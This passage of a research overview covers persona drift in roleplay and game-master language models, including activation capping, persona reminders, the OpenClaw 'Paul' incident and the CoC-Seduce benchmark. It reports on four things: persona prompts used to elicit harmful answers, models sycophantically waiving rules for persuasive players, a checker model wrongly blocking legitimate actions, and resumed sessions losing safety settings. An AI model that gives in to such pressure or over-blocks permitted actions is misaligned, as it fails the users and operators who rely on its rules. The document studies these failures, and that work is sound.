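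The researchers then tried to predict a reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. So the position depended mostly on what the user had just said. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the assistant. Emotional confessions, demands to describe what being an AI feels like, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away, plausibly because a user in distress or a demand to describe inner experience calls for a different kind of speaker than a practical request does.

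This fits poorly with the idea that a character gradually wears away. If assigned characters behave similarly, Odo could slip towards the assistant in one turn and come back in the next. In a similar case study from the paper, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its activations moved far from the assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, and requests for practical explanations brought them back. After enough explanations, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. However, a user's message also depends on the conversation before it, so some of the effect attributed to the latest message probably comes from the earlier conversation.

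### Holding a model in place

The remedy in *The Assistant Axis* is activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If *h* is the model's activation at some layer, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1) and *τ* the minimum, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis. A reply at or above the minimum is left alone. If it is three units below, the software moves it up three units and changes nothing else. The best settings applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the minimum close to the default assistant's average position.

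The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Combined performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so new tests might show a somewhat worse trade-off. None of the four tests measures how well a model plays a character.

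Holding a model to its default assistant persona is the wrong approach for a roleplay product. The capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A capped Odo might likewise keep calling himself a guard while behaving like customer support.

The same technique could in principle hold the model at a different position, such as Odo's. A developer could average the activations from good examples of Odo's lines, then keep the activations of later replies between a minimum and a maximum around that average. *The Assistant Axis* doesn't test this, and the axis alone wouldn't be enough, because it measures distance from the assistant and many characters are equally far away. An angel and a demon were at similar distances, though the demon gave more harmful answers. Holding Odo in particular would require more directions. In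 the paper, it took between 4 and 19 to capture 70% of the variation among roles. The software would also have to let the range move if Odo changed for a good reason.

Moving a model away from the assistant also carries a safety risk. When the researchers followed various role prompts with harmful questions, models that started near the assistant rarely gave harmful answers. Such answers became more common with distance from the assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Capping requires access to the network's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

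### Reminding the model

That company can still change the prompt. The system prompt normally stays at the top of the context, even when the harness re-sends it every turn, while a reminder puts the persona right next to the reply it should influence. Leins and colleagues compared five such reminder methods in the simulated students with ADHD described earlier. They ran 200 conversations of 28 messages with each method and 200 with no reminder, for a total of 1,200.

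Four of the methods used fixed reminders, which either repeated the complete persona or told the model in two sentences to remember the persona in its system prompt. The researchers sent each kind either on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, or whenever the judges' symptom score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. The fifth method also waited for drift, but a second model compared the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences. For Odo, the second model might write that his last answers had been long and eager, and that he should now make the player wait. The harness removed each reminder after one reply.

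Symptom scores could range from 0 to 54. They started between 26 and 28 on average, and without reminders the students had lost most of their symptoms by the end:

| Reminder | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two fixed sentences | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
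| Complete persona | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Newly written instruction | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% figure covers only the period after the eighth message, when reminders could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, students with newly written instructions lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 points lost by those without reminders.

Sending reminders only after drift had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It didn't save many reminders, since drift typically triggered each of the two fixed texts four or five times out of a possible five. A trigger also can't act until the character has slipped. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points between measurements when there was no reminder and hardly changed when there was one. This contrast suggests that a reminder's effect wears off quickly, though part of the contrast comes from the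 steep early decline before any reminders. Sending five scheduled reminders instead of three helped only a little.

The model that wrote the new instructions saw the student's score on each of the 18 symptoms, which a game master might not have. The researchers then measured success with the same questionnaire, so some of the improvement could come from correcting exactly what the judges scored. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that "you have become too talkative" helps more than "remember your persona". A harness could also keep the character's identity in a retrieval system and fetch the part that each reply needs.

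### When the other speaker is also a model

Much of the evidence on drift comes from conversations between two language models, and such conversations have tendencies of their own. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) examined 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and others between different models. The researchers represented the meaning of each reply as a point and tracked the points through the debate. When copies of a model debated each other, their replies started in much the same region as other models' replies but ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The paper calls these end regions attractors, and they also appeared when neither side had a position to defend.

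When different models debated, each drew the other towards the region where its own debates with itself ended. Their final replies were on average 24% closer together than the final replies of their debates with themselves. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's region, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The paper also describes a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, a state known as "spiritual bliss".

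A drift score from self-chat, such as the one Li and colleagues reported, may therefore partly reflect two copies of a model reinforcing each other's habits as they move toward their usual end region. A human player doesn't share those habits, so self-chat could exaggerate the drift a player would see or change its direction. *The Assistant Axis* offers stronger evidence on this point because its pattern held when the simulated user changed. But the debates in the attractor study had no rich personas to maintain, so they don't show how strongly these end regions pull on a character like Odo.

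In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied echoing, a more blatant form of partner influence in which a speaker abandons its own role and talks as if it had its partner's. A client asking for advice might start giving it. They suspected that the way software stores the conversation partly caused this, because the same line means something different to each speaker. When the client says "I haven't slept for a week," it is describing its own experience, which the adviser needs to treat as information about someone else.

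Luo and Laban's software stores each line with its speaker's name. Before a model replies, the software relabels the whole history from that model's point of view, marking the model's lines as SELF and the other speaker's as PARTNER. The words and their order stay the same. They compared this with an ordinary labelled transcript, using 50 personas, three conversations per persona and up to 20 messages per conversation.

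With the ordinary transcript, human reviewers found echoing in 9 to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the relabelled transcript, they found none. An LLM judge had flagged 3 to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the finding of no echoing depends on the reviewers having been right to overrule it. Relabelling also reduced subtler drift but did not eliminate it. Luo and Laban measured this drift by asking the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation during the conversation and comparing the answers with those it gave at the start. The drift decreased in nearly every comparison, but DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no reliable change in how much its motivation drifted.

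*SPASM* tested older models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus), but its fix is easy to apply and needs no training. It is most relevant to games in which separate models play Odo, his captain and the smuggler they are questioning. The labels can cover any number of speakers, though the experiments had only two. When one player talks to one character, an ordinary chat format already separates the two sides, so the fix may help little.

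### Training for consistency

Capping, reminders and relabelling don't change the model's weights. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) does, on the view that ordinary training causes part of the problem. Training for helpfulness tends to make models cheerful, which makes it harder for them to play depressed patients, and these simulated patients often seem cured after a few kind words from the therapist. Similarly, simulated students in earlier work were easily persuaded to switch to a learning style that made the teacher's job easier, and teacher models exploited this during training.

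The researchers defined three consistency scores, all based on an LLM judge's verdicts of 1 or 0:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines that fit its persona.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict no earlier line.
- Question-and-answer consistency uses questions whose correct answers come from the persona. After each line, a model answers them from the dialogue so far, and the score is the share of correct answers.

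Suppose Odo's persona says that he takes no bribes and doesn't mention where he grew up. With one test question, "Does Odo take bribes?", six of his lines might score like this:

| Odo's line | Fits persona | Fits all earlier lines | Question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I take no coin." | 1 | – | 1 |
| "Born in this fort. Never left it." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Swam in the capital's harbour as a boy." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
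| "Ten silver and I saw nothing." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Rain by nightfall." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Gate shuts at dusk." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The statement about the harbour contradicts something Odo invented himself, so only the line-to-line score detects it. The bribe lowers the persona score for one line, but it keeps lowering the question-and-answer score because the dialogue as a whole now suggests that he can be bribed.

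The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that receive a higher numerical reward, to train Llama-3.1-8B to play a patient, a student and an ordinary conversation partner. The reward for each reply was based on only one of the three scores, prompt-to-line consistency, with the whole conversation so far as input. The researchers chose this score because it took little compute and, in their view, captured people's judgements most reliably. Across all three scores, the judge agreed with human raters in about 80% of cases or somewhat fewer, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other.

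After training, prompt-to-line consistency was 58.5% higher than the original model's in ordinary conversation, 37.6% higher for patients and 20.6% higher for students. It stayed high as conversations lengthened to 60 turns, and was higher than with two other training methods, including plain imitation of example dialogues. Before training, the model scored about 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82 in these settings, so gains of this size would bring it close to the maximum.

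These gains are in the same score that the training rewarded. Human raters confirmed the improvement, but they rated only ten of the new dialogues. The tests reused personas from the study's own collection, so it is hard to say how well the training would carry over to a character that a player invents.

Prompt-to-line consistency is also a static standard, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may punish justified changes. A patient who feels slightly better after good therapy could lose reward for saying so.

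## The Paul incident, in which an always-on agent lost its character

Most evidence on how models lose a character comes from experiments, but *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) starts from a failure in everyday use. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul answered an ordinary greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. It also denied having direct access to Discord, the chat service they were using.

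Paul was a persona played by Claude Opus 4.5. It ran on a customised copy of OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to chat apps and keeps it running all day. OpenClaw regularly prompts the agent with an automatic message called a heartbeat. According to UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine*, the agent by default reads a checklist every 30 minutes, then either messages the user or quietly confirms that all is well. Paul's confirmation was a fixed code, and it had answered a series of these checks before the greeting.

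The user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

### The first suspect

Repetition seemed the obvious cause. A long run of identical checks, each with the same reply, might have weakened Paul's character, much as practical requests weakened the characters in *Persistent Personas?* over 100 rounds.

Fraile Navarro had a backup of the machine that contained the complete conversation, Paul's persona files, the heartbeat instructions and the source code from the time. This was enough to recreate the setup with the same model version, heartbeat prompt and Discord message format. The model wrote its own replies to the heartbeats, and one test replayed the recovered conversation word for word. None of the 46 test messages produced a failure.

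Zero out of 46 doesn't prove that repetition is harmless, because a true failure rate of 6% would still produce a clean run of that length about one time in twenty. But even an exact replay didn't fail, so the reconstruction was probably missing something. It called the model directly through Anthropic's API, with Paul's persona in the system prompt every time. On Paul's own machine, calls to the model passed through additional software.

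### What the harness left out

OpenClaw had been running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a separate program that called the model. Claude Code has its own system prompt, and OpenClaw added Paul's persona to it as an extra block.

OpenClaw's source code included this block in the command that started a session but not in the command that resumed one. Claude Code saved the conversation between commands, but not the extra block. From the second turn on, every heartbeat and user message therefore went to a model that had Paul's conversation without Paul's persona. The model also no longer had the heartbeat instructions or the information about Discord, which were in the same block.

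To confirm this, Fraile Navarro logged what Claude Code sent to the API during a two-turn session. The system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters, 38% of the first turn's prompt, were the sections OpenClaw had added. All 21 messages of the conversation history arrived intact. These lengths come from a test session, so the explanation of the original incident also depends on the source code in the backup.

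OpenClaw's default settings had the same fault, so it wasn't limited to one user's modified copy. In the February 2026 version of the documentation page *CLI Backends*, the defaults for Claude Code send the system prompt only on the "first" turn. The page describes Claude Code as a fallback for when the usual connection to a model fails. A fallback that answers only one message never reaches a second turn, which may help explain why the problem went unnoticed.

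### With the persona and without it

The fault removed the persona but kept the conversation intact, which made it useful for an experiment. Fraile Navarro ran Opus 4.5 through Claude Code, gave it 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, and then sent the original greeting. The software re-sent the persona on every turn in 20 control sessions. In 40 others, it sent the persona only on the first turn, as OpenClaw had done in February.

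A reply could fail by including the heartbeat code, by not recognising that the user was writing on Discord, or by treating Paul as someone else. An LLM judge from a different model family scored the last two failures without knowing which sessions had the persona. Its scores agreed closely with a human coder's (kappa 0.93 for Discord and 0.80 for Paul). Fraile Navarro had fixed the sample sizes, predictions and scoring rules in advance.

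None of the 20 control sessions failed in any of these ways, while 37 of the 40 others did. The table shows the failures without the persona, out of ten sessions per row:

| Heartbeats before the greeting | Heartbeat code in the reply | Discord not recognised | Paul treated as someone else | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

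The groups are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, so the failure rate didn't climb with the number of heartbeats, contrary to what the repetition theory had predicted. More heartbeats did change the form of the failures. After one heartbeat, five of the ten replies contained only the code. After 15, none did, and the model was more likely to explain in full sentences that the message was for Paul.

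The model could also stay in character without the persona. In 20 further sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with an exchange between Paul and a human that clearly showed Paul's character, then resumed without the persona. None of the replies treated Paul as someone else. This fits Xiang's finding that part of a prompt can carry over into the text a model writes.

It isn't clear which feature of the human exchange protected Paul. A heartbeat comes from a machine and contains nothing about who Paul is, so the comparison changed both the sender and the content. Testing small talk from a human, or an automatic message full of details about Paul's life, would help separate the two effects.

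The model spoke as Paul again once the software resent the persona. When the software restored the missing block along with the greeting, all ten sessions passed. The block also named Discord as the channel, which might have been enough to prevent the failure, so Fraile Navarro removed that hint and restored the rest, and all ten sessions passed again. In five more conversations, the software sent the persona, left it out for a turn and then sent it again. Each time the persona returned, the model went from discussing Paul to speaking as him. However, the block also held the heartbeat instructions, so these tests don't show how much of the effect came from the description of Paul alone.

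All of these experiments used one version of Claude Opus 4.5 and one kind of harness, and the heartbeats came in quick succession instead of over hours or days. No model can follow a prompt it doesn't receive, so the same fault would make any model lose its persona, but other models may differ in how soon they drop the character and how long a good conversation can sustain it.

### Talking about Paul and talking as Paul

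In February, one objection from the user had seemed to fix the problem. Fraile Navarro sent the same objection in the 37 failed sessions, and normal conversation resumed in only 13 of them (35%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 51%). The most common response was to treat the objection as part of somebody else's conversation too.

Most of the agents that recovered still did not go back to being Paul. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, while all 17 controls that had received the persona on every turn did. Of the other recovered agents, 13 identified themselves as Claude and did not accept that they were Paul, and four said they were Claude and described Paul as a role or label.

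These counts depend on a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after seeing the answers. No agent in either group simply said that it was Paul. The controls typically gave Paul's name and added that they ran on Opus 4.5. Under the original rules, three LLM coders disagreed about whether such an answer counted as Paul, and the number of controls they passed ranged from 6 to all 17, depending on the coder. A second scheme accepted only answers that didn't mention the underlying model, so no agent in either group passed. Under the final scheme, the coders judged which identity the model claimed as its own, and all three agreed on every answer.

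Results from a scoring scheme revised after the fact usually call for caution, and Fraile Navarro reports the revised result as a secondary analysis. But the original rules gave a result in the same direction. The judge chosen in advance counted 0 of the 18 recovered agents and 15 of the 17 controls as Paul, and the two groups differed in all three coders' scores.

Fraile Navarro describes the change as a gap between a represented identity and an enacted one. An identity is represented when the model's context contains information about it, and enacted when the model speaks as that character, so that "I" refers to the character. For example, a model that says "Odo takes no bribes" and one that says "I take no coin" show the same knowledge of the guard, but only the second is playing him.

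Ordinary conversation often doesn't show whether an agent has lost its persona. An agent can remind its user about a three o'clock meeting in the same words whether it is speaking as Paul or as Claude. Fraile Navarro ran another ten sessions without the persona and removed Paul's name from the greeting. None of the replies treated Paul as someone else. When asked directly, though, all ten agents said they were Claude, so the name in the original greeting had only made the change visible.

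A transcript that reads normally is therefore weak evidence that the character has survived. By Bayes' rule, a normal reply changes the odds that the model is still enacting the persona as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(normal reply | persona enacted) / P(normal reply | persona lost)

In the sessions without Paul's name, every agent that had lost the persona still gave a normal-looking reply. If agents that still have the persona always do so too, such a reply is equally likely from both and is no evidence that the persona is intact. Ten sessions are too few to be sure that agents without the persona always reply this way. The probability could plausibly be about 0.74, but a normal-looking reply would then still be only about 1.35 times as likely from an agent with the persona as from one without it.

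OpenClaw's delivery software at the time would have hidden some of the evidence as well. It stripped the heartbeat code from the beginning and end of each reply, and sent nothing if no text remained. Of the 37 failed replies, 9 would not have been sent, so the agent would have seemed to ignore the user. The other 28 would have arrived, 19 of them without the code that showed something was wrong.

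The identity question shows only which identity a model claims. The experiments didn't measure whether the recovered agents had also lost Paul's manner or judgement, and a model might call itself Claude and still do everything Paul would have done. Asking a model who it is also encourages it to disclose what it is, although the controls got the same question and still answered as Paul.

It is also uncertain why the agents turned into Claude. Fraile Navarro connects this with the default assistant that *The Assistant Axis* found in the activations of other models. But when Paul's persona disappeared, 27,478 characters of Claude Code's prompt remained, written for a coding assistant. The experiments can't separate the effect of the model's training from that of the remaining prompt. A roleplay app that lost its whole system prompt might see a different result.

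In a game, the same fault would remove rules as well as a character's identity. Odo's description is in the same system prompt as the rule that a player gets one try per lock. If the player stops for the night and the harness resumes the game without that prompt, the model can still read that the armoury door stayed locked on turn 20, but it no longer has the rule that forbids another try. Odo's earlier lines might keep him sounding right for a while, so the first visible mistake could be the armoury door opening on a second try.

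The harness can detect this more reliably than a reader can. Before each request, it can compare the system prompt with the intended one. In the logged session, that check would have caught the missing 17,176 characters on the second turn, before the model replied.

### The repair, and other faults in resumed sessions

Three months after the incident, someone independently reported that resumed OpenClaw sessions were running as generic Claude. According to Fraile Navarro, the developers fixed this by making OpenClaw re-send the persona on every turn by default. They kept the old behaviour as a legacy mode, so anyone using that mode or an older version still has the problem. The fix probably works, since the 20 control sessions re-sent the persona in the same way and none failed.

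The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *CLI backends* no longer includes the "first" setting among the defaults for Claude Code, but the setting still appears in a sample configuration for connecting other command-line agents. Anyone who copies that configuration for an agent that doesn't save its system prompt could recreate the fault.

By November, OpenClaw's *CLI backends* described a more thorough change. On normal agent turns, OpenClaw's prompt now replaces Claude Code's coding prompt, except for a short identity line that Claude Code still adds. This removes most of the competing identity that Paul's model was left with. OpenClaw also turns off a Claude Code feature that saves system prompts, so a resumed session gets the current instructions instead of an old copy. OpenClaw now states that moving a session to another machine doesn't switch the agent to a generic coding prompt.

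Other agent software has had similar problems. Fraile Navarro cites a report that Claude Code's resume command doesn't restore custom system prompts, and another that an agent harness called pi doesn't save a session's tool and system prompt options. Resuming a session can also lose safety settings. *Ring-0 by Default*, a 2026 study of coding agents, found that resumed sessions keep their scheduled tasks but not their permission mode.

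A harness can also lose the conversation history instead of the prompt. In May 2026, OpenClaw (2026) fixed a fault it called "conversation amnesia", in which a replacement Claude session started without the earlier history. The same release corrected a mistake that could load an agent's startup rules from the wrong folder after compaction. Users are likely to notice lost history sooner than a lost persona, because they will mention something from earlier and find that the agent has no record of it.

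## Call of Cthulhu rulings and the persuasive player

Paul lost his instructions because the software stopped sending them. A game master can also have a rule in its prompt but waive it because the player makes a good case. *Seduced by the Narrative* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a benchmark called CoC-Seduce. The benchmark uses Call of Cthulhu, a horror game about investigating mysteries in which the game master is called the Keeper.

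Under the rule being tested, an action with meaningful risk or difficulty needs a dice roll. Routine actions succeed and impossible ones fail without a roll. The benchmark counts two kinds of mistake: a free success, where a risky action succeeds without a roll, and a needless roll, where the player has to roll for something routine.

The researchers preferred Call of Cthulhu to D&D because a typical D&D action, such as casting a fireball, leaves little doubt about whether to roll. Call of Cthulhu players tend to add atmosphere, emotion and excuses when they describe their actions.

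### One action in four phrasings

Suppose a player wants to sneak past Odo at night. He is awake, ten paces away, and loose gravel covers the yard. These facts call for a Stealth roll however the player describes the attempt. CoC-Seduce words every action in four ways, which here might be:

| Wording | The player's message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "I try to cross the yard without Odo hearing me." |
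| Claimed expertise | "I poached deer for ten years, so I cross the yard unheard, as I always do." |
| Spurious reasoning | "Cold air carries sound upwards, so my footsteps pass over Odo's head and he hears nothing." |
| Omitted risk | "I walk quickly across the yard and slip into the tower." |

None of these messages changes the gravel or Odo's hearing. A player who first wrapped rags around their boots would change the situation, and a Keeper might then make the roll easier but would still require it.

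GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 samples, for a total of 5,376. Of these, 4,608 describe actions that need a roll. They cover 16 skills, from climbing and lockpicking to first aid and library research, in four settings: a 1920s city, a modern city, the wilderness and ancient China. The other 768 describe routine actions. Two experienced human Keepers reviewed every sample, and a third Keeper checked a random 10%.

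The researchers then asked 22 models to rule on the samples one at a time. The prompt contained the rule, the scene's facts, the player's message and an instruction to judge strictly by the facts. The model answered whether the action needed a roll, which skill applied and, in up to 30 words, why.

### How often the models gave in

On average, the models got 7.95% of rulings wrong. They let 9.26% of actions that needed a roll succeed without one, and asked for a needless roll on only 0.08% of routine actions. The table shows the percentage of rulings that were wrong. The four wording columns cover only actions that needed a roll, while the last column covers all rulings.

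| Model | Neutral | Claimed expertise | Spurious reasoning | Omitted risk | All rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69 | 5.64 | 3.04 | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 9.42 | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69 | 5.21 | 19.53 | 6.08 | 7.18 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.09 | 16.67 | 21.70 | 1.39 | 8.58 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5.56 | 14.15 | 19.53 | 11.55 | 10.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.41 | 25.61 | 23.61 | 15.28 | 16.48 |
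| GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 19.01 | 43.14 | 14.32 | 18.17 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.63 | 9.58 | 17.05 | 6.78 | 7.95 |

Spurious reasoning produced almost five times as many errors as neutral wording, and differences between scenes can't explain the gap because each scene appears in all four wordings. Spurious reasoning was the most effective wording against 17 of the 22 models. Claude Sonnet 5 was no more lenient towards a self-declared expert than towards a player who claimed no expertise, but spurious reasoning raised its error rate more than tenfold.

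A model's accuracy on neutrally worded requests also poorly predicted how well it resisted persuasion. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got about one in a thousand rulings wrong when the wording was neutral, but more than one in five when the player offered spurious reasoning.

### Leniency and its limits

Nearly all the mistakes favoured the player. Chen and colleagues think that models treat a player's message as a creative writing prompt to continue, when they should judge it as a move in the game. A model trained to continue stories smoothly and please its user would make such mistakes. For example, if the player writes that the footsteps pass over Odo's head, the smoothest continuation puts the player in the tower.

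Evidence from customer service fits this explanation. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested retail agents on refund requests that the shop's policy did not clearly settle. In all four models, agents told to be very helpful denied significantly fewer requests than agents told to be direct. The association was fairly weak (Cramér's V of 0.19, where 1 is the maximum), so these instructions explain only a small part of the decisions.

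However, the contrast between 9.26% and 0.08% probably exaggerates how one-sided the models are. The instructions for the routine samples asked for actions with no risk at all, while some of the actions that needed a roll were much less clear-cut. A fair test of leniency would include routine actions that look slightly risky, such as crossing the same gravel yard while Odo is asleep and snoring.

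The answer format may also inflate the number of free successes. Models were instructed to skip the roll when an action was impossible, but the score depended only on whether they called for one. In one of the benchmark's spurious arguments, a player claims that "hydraulic friction" on wet roof tiles will let them jump twice as far. A strict Keeper could rule that the jump is impossible and fails without a roll, which the scoring would count as a free success.

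In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built a game master in which one model checks every player action before another narrates the result. They tried 11 kinds of persuasion on the checking model, including begging, flattery, jokes, lies about the rules and a forged "valid" field in the data. The checking model usually refused the forbidden action, though Llama 3.3 gave in much more often in that role than the far smaller Gemma 2. Models can also be too strict when their job is to look for violations.

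But the checking model also blocked legitimate actions. It stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical, and it stopped a female character from exploring alone while allowing a male character to do the same. All nine human players had at least one action rejected, and three leaned towards calling the rejections unjustified. Six of the nine also found the checks easy or fairly easy to get around, which suggests that the scripted attacks may have overstated how well the checks work. The models were small or old by late 2026, but these results suggest that leniency depends partly on the job a model is given.

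### Why a bad argument works

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied a similar weakness in how models weigh evidence. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as a customer retention rate, and asked for a single estimate. When the outlying source described a plausible method, the models moved towards its figure. Adding valid statistics increased its influence further, and adding statistically impossible ones produced about 74% of that further increase.

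When the six models reviewed the claim by itself, they all caught an absurdly narrow confidence interval at least 95% of the time, but they did much worse on a subtler flaw. They rarely used this ability in the chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that one such interval looked suspicious, then decided to give the source significant weight anyway.

A model acting as Keeper may be doing something similar. It might say no if asked directly whether cold air would stop a guard from hearing footsteps, but still count that explanation in the player's favour during a ruling. Complete nonsense would probably work less well, since technical jargon from the wrong field had very little influence in the chat experiment.

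Two other studies seem at first to contradict the importance of wording. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a user pushed eight models towards an answer or opinion for three turns. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than fallacies (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) also found that stronger wording usually added little, but citing a textbook the model couldn't look up made five of seven models readier to concede.

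The difference is probably that Yang and colleagues put general appeals, such as popularity or sunk costs, in front of a fixed demand, while the cold-air argument gives a specific reason why this action should succeed. A citation also looks like evidence, and models seem to respond more to apparent evidence than to forceful language.

### Newer models and longer thinking

Newer models were not always better than older ones in the same family. GPT-5.4 made more errors than GPT-5 (18.17% against 14.34%), while GPT-5.5 made far fewer than either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's error rate was more than four times that of the older DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet got worse between versions 4.5 and 4.6, then improved in Sonnet 5.

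CoC-Seduce labels only two of its 22 models as reasoning models, and both did worse than most. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, is the oldest model tested, so age may explain its result. Response times also suggest that some of the models labelled "standard" reasoned before answering. GPT-5 took 16 seconds on average and Qwen3.7-Max took 23, compared with 14 for DeepSeek-R1 and just over one for GPT-4.1.

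The two versions of Qwen3-235B make a better comparison. The Thinking version had a higher error rate overall because it waived many more rolls when the player used neutral wording or left out the risk. But bad arguments affected it less. Its error rate rose by 14 percentage points between neutral wording and spurious reasoning, while the Instruct version's rose by nearly 22.

Reasoning may help a model see through a player's argument, but it may also give the model more chances to justify skipping a roll. It helps most when the model can check the answer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to a wrong answer on 19.2% of hard logic puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna on 12.5%. With maximum reasoning, neither gave in on any. On personal choices, which have no correct answer, reasoning lowered Sonnet 5's rate of agreement from 44.2% to 25.2%, but Luna's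 stayed around 90%. Whether a dash across a yard involves "meaningful" risk falls somewhere between these two kinds of question.

A game master also needs to be somewhat open to argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes the same tension for legal judges, who must be open to good arguments without letting the more skilful advocate win every case. It cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, so the CoC-Seduce result may not hold for other kinds of decisions.

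Telling a model to be suspicious can make it reject correct claims as well as false ones. Basta and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 to change its answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced the model's concession rate from 97% to 11% if the user was wrong, but also from 99% to 38% if the user was right. A Keeper with a similar instruction might reject a player's true claim to have wrapped their boots in rags.

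### What the average depends on

The 7.95% figure depends heavily on which model wrote the test samples. Gemini's samples produced errors 17% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4's. Gemini may write more persuasive arguments, but each model also invented its own scenes. Even with neutral wording, models gave free successes on 6.71% of required rolls in Gemini's scenes and 0.34% in GPT-5.4's, so Gemini's scenes were harder or less clear-cut. Having every model write arguments for the same scenes would separate the effect of the arguments from that of the scenes.

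Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary narration can be hard to tell apart from a hidden excuse, and they did not measure how often a new human Keeper would disagree with the official answers. Doubtful scenes matter less when comparing the four wordings, because each scene appears in all of them.

The setting made little difference. Free successes were slightly more common in ancient China, at 10.4%, than in the other settings, at 8.4 to 9.4%. An earlier version of the paper, with 20 models, described systematic gaps in the models' knowledge of other cultures. The later version added GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and weakened this claim.

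The benchmark leaves out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation because human Keepers differ too much in how they handle them. These skills may be the hardest for a model to rule on. When a player gives a moving speech to get past Odo, the speech is both an action in the story and an attempt to influence the model that decides whether it works.

### Twenty rolls in one session

An error rate of 9.26% means nearly two free successes in a session with 20 required rolls. If the rulings were independent, the chance of getting through all 20 without a free success would be 0.9074^20, or about 14%.

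The 14% figure describes an average model facing an even mix of the four wordings. With each model's own rate, the chance of a clean session would be 56% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 48% for Claude Sonnet 5 and less than 1% for GPT-5.4. The average across all 22 models is about 22%, which is higher than 14% because the errors are concentrated in the weaker models.

Rulings within a session are probably not independent either. A player who likes to argue from physics will do it repeatedly, and one who says "I try to" will rarely trigger the problem. The formula would then underestimate the share of clean sessions, as with the earlier mix of quiet and difficult sessions. A waived roll also stays in the transcript, where the player can cite it as a precedent.

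Errors also cluster in experiments with repeated pressure. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end appeared right after the user's first push, so a model that resisted once usually kept resisting. But the user kept pushing for the same answer, whereas each roll in a game raises a new question.

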